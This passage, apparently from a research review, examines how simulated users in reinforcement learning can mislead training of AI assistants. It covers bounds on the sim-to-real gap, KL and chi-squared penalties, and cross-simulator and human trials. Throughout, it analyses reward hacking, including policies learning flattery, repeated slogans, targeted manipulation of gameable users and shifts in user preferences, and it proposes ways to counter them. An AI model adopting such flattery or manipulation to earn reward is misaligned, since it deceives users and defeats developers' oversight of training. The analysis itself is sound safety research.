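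Training on a simulated user that responds weakly to emotion is unlikely to teach a policy to use guilt or fear as tactics. But if the policy already uses them, perhaps because it learned them from text written by people, testing it on the same simulated user will make them look nearly harmless.

The wording of a question can change how a simulated person reacts. Pohl and colleagues reversed each topic for half of their participants, so some saw the claim that everyone should receive a basic income and others saw its opposite. After the comments, people's support for a basic income fell by about the same amount either way (0.43 and 0.36 points). Support among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated people fell by 0.54 points when they had seen the favourable claim, but by only 0.05 when they had seen the opposing one. A policy that controls the wording of a question could exploit this sensitivity without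 making any argument.

### Differences between people

Pohl and colleagues also asked their participants to rank the three comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings had almost no relation to those of the people they were simulating. The average correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order.

This apparently complete failure partly reflects how much people disagreed among themselves. One participant would rank a comment first and another would rank it last, so no general idea of a good argument could have predicted the rankings well. But the models were also too consistent, tending to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating.

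Adding biographical detail doesn't seem to fix this. When Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic and personality information from three of the models' instructions, accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall. Almost none of that information predicted how the real participants' opinions changed. In some models, it still affected how much the personas changed their minds, with agreeableness having an effect in Claude Opus 4.6 and ethnicity and education in GPT-5.2. Al Ali and colleagues found a related problem in political personas, which had roughly the right party leanings but varied too little within each group and reproduced ideological stereotypes.

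*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) provides some evidence that simulated users do respond as people do. People and role-playing models judged whether news claims were true after reading arguments for and against. City dwellers did better than rural participants and men did better than women, and GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern when it played these groups. But only two people per group read the arguments, with two more in a control condition, and they read arguments written by a model, while the models read arguments written by people. Matching the order of a few group averages is also much easier than predicting which claims will mislead which people. On individual claims, the correlation between human and simulated judgements was 0.41 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.12 for a Llama model and 0.03 for a Qwen model.

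Simulated users vary too little, which makes them too easy to satisfy with one method during training. If every persona finds the same kind of argument convincing, a policy can use it on all of them and never learn to notice when it is failing. The policy would then use the same kind of argument on real users who dislike it.

### How belief changes during a conversation

Measuring a person's opinion only before and after a conversation misses how it changed along the way. Someone who ends ten points from where they began may have drifted there steadily, or may have jumped further and then moved partly back. Moore and colleagues built a system, PersuasionTrace, that asks for the opinion again after every message from the persuader.

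They recorded 255 conversations between people and GPT-5, most of them four turns long:

| Group | Conversations | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | Written chat about a set claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid" |
| Personal | 106 | The participant supplied a real decision, such as whether to leave a job, and the chat ran for 2 to 10 turns |
| Audio | 24 | Spoken conversation with a transcript on screen |
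| Related beliefs | 84 | The participant also rated beliefs connected to the claim |
| Control | 9 | The conversation was about something other than the claim being rated |

The standard, personal and audio groups all moved significantly more than the control group. This is decent evidence that GPT-5 persuaded people, but the control group was very small, so it is weak evidence about how much.

Everyone in the related-beliefs group discussed the same claim about social media, and a clustering program divided them by how their opinions moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions changed by an average of 0.039 in one cluster of 44 people and 0.437 in the other, of 40. People in the second cluster typically shifted a long way early on, drifted part of the way back and then settled. They had also tended to receive more emotional messages. Moore and colleagues had set the program to find two clusters,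 so it would have returned two in any case, and they accept that the division mostly reflects how much people moved. It still fits what Pohl and colleagues saw with written comments, where people either kept their opinion or changed it substantially.

The researchers then built a simulated person meant to change its mind more like people do. It holds its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which gives each statement a probability and specifies how believing one statement affects belief in others. For example, the claim that social media make people stupid might depend on the belief that short videos shorten attention spans. The networks cover 27 claims, with an average of about 3.5 supporting beliefs each. The simulated person starts with a level of belief and a tendency to respond to logic, emotion or authority.

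Each message from the persuader then goes through the following steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each argument a, it estimates how strongly the argument supports the persuader's side (p, from 0 to 1), which beliefs it bears on, how relevant it is to each (r, from 0 to 1), and how far it uses logic, emotion and authority.
2. The simulator combines the last of these with the person's disposition into a force φ. For a belief n, the scaled force is f = (φ/3) × r, and the direction of the evidence is u = 2(p − 0.5).
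3. If u is positive, the simulator multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + f × u. If u is negative, it divides them by 1 + f × |u|. The links carry the change to the other beliefs, including the claim under discussion.
4. A language model writes the person's reply on the basis of the updated beliefs.

Suppose an argument has a force of 2, a relevance of 0.9 and a support score of 0.8. Then f is 0.6, u is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36. A belief with a probability of 40% rises to about 48%. One decent argument thus strengthens the belief modestly, and it takes several to change the person's mind.

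Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two prompted ones. One was an ordinary language model told to play the person. The other was also given a description of the belief network in its prompt, but had to work out the changes itself.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Prompted model | Prompted model with the network described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 (real people scored 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
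| Error in reproducing people's final beliefs and changes (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Difference between arguing for and against a claim (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Rank of that repetition among six persuaders | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

The human-likeness scores are the most striking result and perhaps the least dependable, because another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned them. The three simulators are nearly tied when compared directly with people's beliefs, and Moore and colleagues treat that result as a pilot. The network is also only partly based on human data, because language models proposed the supporting beliefs and supplied the probabilities that link them.

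The bottom two rows matter most for training. The researchers wrote a deliberately useless persuader that repeats one sentence every turn, saying either that the claim is true or that it is false. In one case, a prompted simulator initially gave a probability of 2.7% to the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. It gave 3.0% after GPT-5 argued with it, and 92% after the useless persuader repeated its sentence. On average, the repeated sentence moved both prompted simulators more than GPT-5's arguments did. In a comparison with five recent models from different companies, the repeated sentence beat four of them on one prompted simulator and all five on the other.

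Moore and colleagues did not test the repeated sentence on people, so the comparison depends on the assumption that people would ignore it. That assumption is fairly safe for four turns of conversation, although repetition can persuade people over longer periods. A policy rewarded for changing simulated users' minds could learn to repeat its claim instead of arguing for it.

Describing the belief network to the prompted model did not help. Its human-likeness and its error against people's beliefs barely changed, its responses to arguments for and against a claim became more lopsided, and the repeated sentence swayed it even more. The improvement apparently came from updating beliefs outside the language model with a fixed rule. However, this rule needs a separate network for every claim and leaves out trust, threats to a person's identity and other social influences on belief. The simulator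 therefore does not model how an assistant could win agreement by befriending its user.

### Compliance and stubbornness

The simulated people described so far were mostly too easy to persuade, but some experiments found the reverse. In the *ChangeMyView* comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about a third, when the real figure was half by design. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had populations of 140 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship once all its parts have been replaced. Agents run on a Llama model accepted almost any opinion they heard, while those run on a Mistral model readily accepted agreement and mostly resisted dissent. Both populations usually ended up agreeing with the statement they were debating, whether it said the ship was the same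 or different. The experiment had no human group, so it shows how the models differ but not which is closer to people.

The choice of model explains part of the conflict, and the instructions explain much of the rest. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with the models as outside observers, predicting whether a reply would change the mind of the post's author. All eight models became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of replies to accepting about 20% of the same replies. This is probably because a model playing the author faces the argument directly, and its training as an agreeable assistant inclines it to concede. Simulated users in training nearly always face the argument directly too.

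One simulated person can also be both stubborn and compliant. Moore and colleagues' prompted simulator with the network description moved by 0.92 when the persuader argued for restoring felons' right to vote, and not at all when the persuader argued against it. Averaging the two results would make it look moderately persuadable, which it was in neither case. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether simulated users in general are too compliant. Those told to play a person in conversation do seem to tend that way, but the stronger finding is that they give way to the wrong things, and a developer cannot correct that by making them harder to persuade across the board.

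When a simulated user is compliant, nearly every attempt to persuade it succeeds. A careless argument earns as much reward as a careful one, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from. Training therefore doesn't push the policy to improve, and may make it worse if careless arguments are shorter or easier to produce.

A stubborn simulated user gives great weight to the rare attempt that succeeds. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO's formula gives that attempt an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training then strongly reinforces whatever persuaded the simulated user, whether a good argument or a repeated slogan. If successes usually come from a quirk of the simulated user, making the user more stubborn means that each success reinforces exploiting that quirk more strongly. And when no attempt succeeds, even honest arguments that would have convinced a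 real person go unrewarded.

### Lasting changes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions that people reported within minutes. Pohl and colleagues asked for the new opinion right after the comments, and Moore and colleagues limited conversations to 10 minutes. Answers given so soon may reflect a wish to be agreeable or to seem consistent. Asking after every message, as PersuasionTrace does, may also lead people to settle on an answer earlier.

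Moore and colleagues cite work in which conversations with a language model had effects on people that lasted for weeks. A simulated user ordinarily exists only until the conversation ends. A developer could prompt the model as if a month had passed and ask again, but the answer would be another prediction by the model, and there is almost no human data of this kind to check it against.

These experiments cover changes in preferences even less well. They compare simulated and real people mainly on whether they agree with a statement, and a survey can record an opinion about basic income, for example, in one question. But an assistant used daily might change what a person wants from advice, so that they come to prefer reassurance to accuracy or stop wanting a second opinion. Training that penalizes a policy for changing its users' preferences would need a simulator that reproduces such changes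 accurately.

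## How optimization turns simulator errors into reward

A simulated user can be nearly right on average and still train a policy that does badly with people. Small errors in the simulated user's messages carry forward because each message shapes the rest of the conversation. Training also moves the policy toward the replies that earn the most reward, and these may be the ones to which the simulated user reacts least like a person.

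### A limit on the sim-to-real gap

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far errors in the user's messages can change a policy's reward. For a fixed policy π,

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δ_i, summed over the turns i = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

J_real(π) is the policy's average total reward per conversation with real users, and J_sim(π) is the same average with the simulator. H is the number of turns, and R_max is the largest absolute reward possible in one turn. The simulator's error at turn i, δ_i, compares how likely the simulator and a real user are to send each possible next message, given the conversation up to and including the policy's reply at that turn. It is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities over all possible messages, averaged over the policy's conversations with real users.

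Suppose real users accept a flawed edit 40% of the time and otherwise reject it, while the simulated user accepts it 45% of the time. The error is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

The proof compares the real and simulated conversations turn by turn. Let Δ_t be the difference between the two sets of conversation histories at turn t, measured in the same way as δ. Both sets start alike, so Δ_0 = 0. If the same simulator continued both sets, the difference could not grow, because the simulator responds to identical histories with identical probabilities. If real users continue one of the sets instead, the difference grows by at most δ_t. Therefore Δ_(t+1) ≤ Δ_t + δ_t, and Δ_t is at most the sum of all earlier errors. The rewards at turn t can differ by at most R_max (Δ_t + δ_t), so an error at turn i counts at that turn and every later one, H − i times in all.

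With R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1 at each turn, the limit is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5 for a 5-turn conversation and 5.5 for a 10-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. The limit grows more slowly when the whole reward comes at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Only the accumulated difference between the histories matters then, so the limit is R_max times the sum of the errors, which is 0.5 for 5 turns and 1.0 for 10.

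These are upper limits, and the actual gap may be much smaller. Every difference in wording adds to δ, even one with no effect on the task. If a simulated user ended every message with "thank you" and real people never did, δ would be at its maximum of 2, yet the policy might perform just as well with real people. To get a useful estimate, a developer would have to group messages by meaning, such as acceptances, rejections and questions.

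A more serious limitation for training is that the result applies to one fixed policy. Since δ depends on the conversations the current policy produces, it changes as the policy learns. Let B_0 be the limit for the starting policy π_0 and B_1 the limit for the trained policy π_1. If training has raised the simulated reward, then

J_real(π_1) ≥ J_sim(π_1) − B_1 ≥ J_sim(π_0) − B_1 ≥ J_real(π_0) − B_0 − B_1.

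Real performance therefore cannot have fallen by more than B_0 + B_1. Tests with the starting policy help estimate B_0, but B_1 depends on conversations that do not exist before training.

### The selection effect

Suppose a policy can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The honest reply is worth 0.6 to both the simulated user and a real person. The flattering reply is worth 0.8 to the simulated user but only 0.3 to the person. The starting policy flatters 2% of the time.

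| | Share of flattering replies | Average value to the simulated user | Average value to people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.01 |
| After full optimization | 100% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The simulated user reacts to each reply exactly as before, but the average error is 50 times larger because the policy now gives only the reply that the simulator overrates. A developer who compared the simulator with people on the starting policy's conversations would have found an error of 0.01 and probably approved it. Such a check is not enough to show that a simulator is suitable for training.

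GRPO can find a reply this rare fairly quickly. A group of eight attempts contains at least one flattering reply about 15% of the time, and a group of 32, the size Wang and colleagues used, about 48% of the time. When only one reply in a group flatters, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as any other lone success, because the formula divides by the spread of rewards within the group. A flattering reply rated 0.61 would get the same advantage as one rated 0.8. Real ratings also vary for other reasons, which would often hide such a small error, but a consistent error can still add up over thousands of groups.

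*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this effect to define reward hacking. The developer trains on a substitute that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the substitute leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In one of the paper's tests, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers, and average speed is the substitute for short journeys. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained policy blocked the ramps onto the highway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast while the cars on the ramps were stuck.

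Even a high correlation between simulated and real values gives little protection. Suppose the flattery example also includes careless replies, worth 0.2 to both the simulated user and people, and the starting policy gives 20% careless, 78% honest and 2% flattering replies. The correlation is then 0.91. But the flattering reply still has the highest simulated value, so unrestricted training lowers the average real value from 0.514 to 0.3.

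The average error can also stay small after training if the policy flatters only the users who reward flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found policies that learned to single out gameable users who made up 2% of the simulated population. With the values above, flattering only those users would give an error of 0.5 for them and an average error of 0.01 across all users.

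### Wrong messages and wrong ratings

The limit that Wang and colleagues prove covers only the user's messages. It assumes that a given reply in a given conversation earns the same reward in simulation and in reality. If the simulated user also rates the policy, errors in the rating come on top. Let ρ_t be the average difference between the simulated and real ratings at turn t, ignoring the sign, over the policy's conversations with real users. The limit becomes

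Σ ρ_t + R_max Σ (H − i) δ_i.

A wrong rating counts only once, while a wrong message can affect every later turn. With ρ = 0.1 at each turn, ratings add 0.5 to the limit for 5 turns and 1.0 for 10. But a wrong rating is easier to exploit, because the policy only has to find the overrated reply. In the flattery example, one turn is enough, even if the simulated user's next message is perfectly realistic.

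A simulated user's wrong messages can mislead training even when the score is always correct. Suppose a simulated customer is too forthcoming and answers a request for "the details" with everything the agent needs. The agent makes the right booking and earns a fair reward, but the policy learns to ask vague questions.

Suh and colleagues describe the user as the transition function of the training environment, the part that determines which situation follows from each reply. A simulator fine-tuned on real conversations has learned this function only for the kinds of conversation in its data. As the policy changes during training, its replies can lead to conversations unlike any in that data, where the simulator may write unrealistic messages that the policy can exploit. The simulator's errors can therefore grow even if the simulator stays the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their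 own fine-tuned simulator may have this problem when a policy explores quickly.

People can find the simulator's wrong ratings by rating stored conversations themselves. To find its wrong messages, they have to take over a conversation partway through and continue it themselves, which costs more. Both checks need conversations from the current policy, so a developer would have to repeat the checks as training changes the policy.

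An experiment's design can also separate these errors. Williams and colleagues had simulated users rate the assistant in all four of their settings, but write follow-up messages in only two. In the other two, therapy-like conversations and political questions, the policy gave a single reply and received a rating, so anything harmful it learned there came from the ratings.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

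A developer worried about manipulation might subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant changes what the user wants. This kind of objective comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which concerns systems that choose which items to show a user, for example in a news feed. A system rewarded for long-term engagement can increase its reward by moving people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

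Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list x, and measure engagement by their product uᵀx. They score each chosen item by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown items at random. The training objective is a weighted sum of these scores. An item scores well on all three only if the user would have liked it without the system's influence. Including the preferences developed under random items allows for some natural change, since a penalty based only on initial preferences would also discourage changes that people welcome.

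To estimate these preferences, they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each. The histories contained only the items shown and the items chosen. From each history, the model estimated the user's next preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose turned this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training compared the prediction with the actual choice, so the data could correct an estimate of preferences only through its effect on the predicted choice.

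The same approach can fail in a chatbot if the simulated user underestimates how much a reply changes real people's preferences. Let the score be satisfaction minus the predicted preference shift:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Predicted shift | Real shift | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Training favours B, although A has the better true score. A heavier penalty does not change this, because the predicted shifts are equal, so both predicted scores fall by the same amount and B stays 0.2 ahead. The penalty does discourage manipulation that the simulated user predicts correctly, so the policy will tend toward manipulation that the simulated user fails to predict.

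Carroll and colleagues' results contain a mild version of this error. They needed to know the true preferences to test their method, so they simulated the "real" users too, using rules adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They trained one recommender on the learned user model for engagement alone. The model predicted the recommender's engagement almost exactly (6.49, against a true figure of 6.40), but it missed much of the change in what users wanted and put the sum of all three scores at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36.

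The penalty still worked in this experiment. A recommender trained on the learned model with the penalty had a predicted sum of 15.15 and a true sum of 15.52. The model also ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one in every comparison. This is good evidence that a user model can be useful without being accurate. But the recommenders could choose among only six mixes of content, and the assumed choice rule was the one the "real" users followed. A chatbot has far more possible replies, so it has many more chances to find one like B.

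### Staying close to the starting policy

A common safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(π(a)/π_0(a)) over the replies a that the new policy π gives, where π_0 is the starting policy. Training then maximizes the average reward minus τ times this divergence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the best policy under this penalty is

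π*(a) = π_0(a) exp(V(a)/τ) / Z,

where V(a) is the reward for reply a and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the original example with two replies, this gives:

| Penalty weight τ | Share of flattering replies | Average value to the simulated user | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.605 | 0.593 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.626 | 0.561 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0.705 | 0.442 |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.800 | 0.301 |

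A strong penalty keeps flattery rare, but at every penalty weight the policy flatters more than it did at the start. The penalty also suppresses improvements as much as errors. If the rare reply were a clarifying question worth 0.8 to both the simulated user and real people, its share at each weight would be the same as in the table.

Suh and colleagues used a small weight of 0.001. Wang and colleagues set theirs to zero and relied instead on clipping, which limits each update but does not keep the policy near its starting point over many updates. Neither weight is directly comparable with τ in the table, because the reward scales differ and GRPO rescales rewards.

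*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training tends to settle on one outcome because it maximizes average reward. A KL penalty counteracts this tendency without removing its cause, and it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. This preserves variety but cannot correct a wrong reward, so flattery would still make up 57% of replies in the two-reply example.

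How well a KL penalty works also depends on how extreme the errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the training reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy and no gain in true value. Suppose one reply in a million has an error of 1,000. A policy that gives this reply once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 1 point, with a divergence of about 0.006. If ratings cannot exceed 10, the same change raises the average by at most 0.01.

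Bounded ratings, such as scores from 0 to 10, therefore prevent this extreme case but not ordinary exploitation, which occurs in the flattery example with values between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed, optimization under a weak penalty can bring large real gains, but only if the errors are independent of the true value and that value has no upper limit. A simulated user that overrates flattery violates the independence condition because its errors are largest on replies that serve people badly.

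Laidlaw and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee with a different measure, the chi-squared divergence χ², which averages π(a)/π_0(a) − 1 over the new policy's replies. It penalizes a large increase in a rare reply much more heavily than KL does. Their objective is

J_sim(π) − σ √(1 − r²) √χ²,

where r is the correlation between simulated and real rewards under the starting policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the simulated rewards. If this score is higher than the starting policy's average simulated reward, the real reward has risen too.

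In the example with careless replies, r is 0.91 and the starting average is 0.524. A policy that always flatters has χ² = 1/0.02 − 1 = 49 and a penalized score of about 0.32. An always honest policy scores about 0.56, which guarantees an improvement. The best policy under this objective flatters about 6% of the time, which is more than at the start. But it drops the careless replies and raises the real value from 0.514 to about 0.58.

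Testing a simulator on the starting policy's conversations therefore helps indicate how far training can safely move the policy. But the sample used to estimate r has to include the rare flattering replies. A sample of 50 conversations with one reply each has a 36% chance of containing none, in which case the measured correlation would be perfect and the penalty would disappear.

In longer conversations, a penalty on reply probabilities can also miss the cumulative effect of small changes. If a policy agrees with the user 60% of the time instead of 50%, each turn changes only modestly, but ten agreements in a row become about six times as likely. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies with similar doses could produce very different blood-sugar levels. They got better results there by penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached as well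 as in its actions. Their language-model test used single replies, for which the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so it does not show how much penalizing changes in situations would help in a long conversation.

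## Whether gains made on a simulator carry over to other simulators and to people

If a policy has only learned to exploit its simulator, its gains should shrink or vanish when a person or a different simulator plays the user. A trial with real people is the most direct test, but a cross-simulator test is cheaper.

Testing dialogue policies on simulated users that played no part in their training is older than language-model simulators. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, did this in 2005 with statistical users. Researchers had proposed many user models over the previous decade but had rarely tried the resulting policies on real users, so nobody knew how well the policies would generalize. Much the same was true of language-model simulators twenty years later. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier projects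 tested assistants on the same role-played simulator that had trained them. A high score on that simulator is weak evidence of how the assistant will do with anyone else.

### A predictable customer

Zeng and colleagues trained two customer-service agents that differed only in how predictable their simulated customer was. Both agents started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other.

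Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. If the model gives word i a probability of p_i, then at temperature T it picks that word with a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T). If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1.0 leaves these unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 changes them to about 98% and 2%. The low-temperature customer therefore reacts to a given message in almost the same way every time.

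The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward in training and improved faster. The researchers then tested both agents on tau2-bench at different stages of training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent's scores stayed high to the end. With GPT-4.1, its scores rose and then fell. On the shop cases, they peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training but held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the first agent.

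Zeng and colleagues count the rows where the database differs from the correct final version. A conversation succeeds only if no rows differ, so neither agent could earn its reward just by pleasing the customer. Turns that move the database further from the correct version or break a company rule count against the agent even when the conversation succeeds.

An agent can still exploit a simulated customer who reveals too much, and Zeng and colleagues think the first agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or convenient replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores alone can't confirm this, because the agent may have exploited nothing and simply become worse at handling other replies after practising on a narrow range of them.

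Either way, a developer who tested only on the training simulator would have seen no reason to stop at step 700. The same concern applies to the main result in *LOGIGEN*, a success rate of 79.5% on tau2-bench, up from 40.7% for the untrained model, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The main agent trained at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that held up better when GPT-4.1 played the customer, so much of its improvement may carry over. But several of the agents it was compared with were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer, which may have made the test harder or easier for them.

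### Opposite results in editing and maths

Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of training could help on one task and do harm on another. Their policy was Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. In the editing task, a user vaguely describes the changes they want to a document. The score is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the final document shares with a reference document, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In the maths task, the policy helps a simulated student with a problem and scores 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

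The simulated user was Qwen2.5-7B in training, either role-playing or fine-tuned, and the much larger Qwen3-235B in the final tests. One policy was trained on stored conversations, with no live user.

| Training | Editing score | Correct maths answers | Tokens the policy wrote per editing conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% | 2,470 |
| Stored conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% | 3,090 |
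| Role-played simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% | 4,000 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% | 2,270 |

Training with the role-played simulator raised the maths score by 7 points but lowered the editing score by about 6, leaving it well below the untrained model's score. The editing run lasted only 20 training steps, though each step covered thousands of conversations.

Wang and colleagues blame the drop in editing on the role-played user's habit of accepting bad edits and giving away the reference. A policy that relies on the user to supply the content will do badly with a user who holds it back. In maths, the policy can improve its own reasoning whatever the user is like, which may be why the gain carried over. Greater length could also explain part of the drop in editing, because BLEU falls when a document contains a lot of text that the reference lacks. But training used the same measure, so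 extra text should have lowered the reward there too, unless it brought some advantage with the role-played user.

The fine-tuned simulator removed the harm in editing. Wang and colleagues describe it as aligned with human behaviour, but it learned from 16,028 editing and 1,860 maths conversations in which Qwen3-235B played the user. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers, so the simulator had in effect learned to imitate the test user. The experiment is good evidence that a policy does better after practising with a close copy of the user it will meet, but no people took part, so it provides no evidence about them.

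The fine-tuned simulator's advantage in maths is also uncertain. It is 2.2 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.4 points across three runs with the role-played simulator.

### A trial with 283 people

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with other simulators and with real people. They trained each assistant from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. The four simulators were the simple role-played user, the version with real first messages, the version that adds varied personalities, and the simulator fine-tuned on WildChat. All four came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

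The trial had 283 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. Both assistants replied at every turn, and the conversation continued from whichever reply the participant judged better. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. The trial compared the untrained assistant with two of the trained ones. For each pair of assistants, at least 90 people made at least 450 choices in total, and a tie counted as half a win.

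| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with simple role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant with the simple role-played user raised its score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but had no detectable benefit for people. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a moderate improvement for people, though they still preferred the untrained assistant about four times in ten.

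Participants' comments suggest what each assistant had learned. They often described the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts and clean structure of the assistant trained with role-play, but often called it stiff and full of bullet points.

Suh and colleagues also compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations from WildChat that were held out of training. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation. Three judge models not used in training check that reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

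| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Simple role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real first messages and varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| None (trained on recorded conversations) | 61.0% | 67.9% |

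Simple role-play brought a small gain here, with a win rate of 55.4% (margin of error 2.7 points). A true rate of 54% would fit both this result and the one with people, so these results don't show that role-play training achieved nothing. The simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the WildBench comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

The two assistants in the human trial were trained with simulated users that differed in more than fine-tuning. The simple role-played user invented its first message, while conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with a message written by a real person. On WildBench, real first messages alone account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the two assistants. The trial didn't include assistants trained with better versions of role-play, so it shows only that the fine-tuned simulator beat the simplest alternative. WildBench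 results suggest that it would also beat a carefully built role-played user, but by a smaller margin.

The choice of writing tasks probably also favoured the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing requests and editing. There was no significant difference in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that maths and coding depend on the assistant's problem-solving ability, which improves little through conversations with a simulated user.

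### Training without a simulator

The assistant in the last row of the table never talked to a simulated user. Suh and colleagues gave it the beginnings of real conversations, had it write the next reply, and rewarded that reply using the same judges. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of their comparisons, and beat all three assistants trained on role-play simulators, which weakens the case for training with simulated users.

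WildBench suits the simulator-free method unusually well because both the test and the training use single replies to recorded conversations. The test gives no credit for an early question that leads to a better answer later. In whole conversations with each of the five simulators, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator outscored the simulator-free assistant by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The simulator-free assistant was not tested with people.

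A developer needs recorded conversations to build a fine-tuned simulator. On this evidence, training directly on those recordings gives most of the benefit, and the simulator adds a little in longer conversations. A developer without recordings has to either use role-play or collect recordings, and the results are a fairly strong reason to collect them.

### The cross-simulator results

Suh and colleagues then had every assistant talk to every simulator. They added a fifth simulator that had not been used to train any of the assistants. It was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The scores are averages from the judges, rescaled to 0–100.

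| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with role-play and real first messages | Trained with role-play, real first messages and personalities | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real first messages | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with real first messages and personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
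| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

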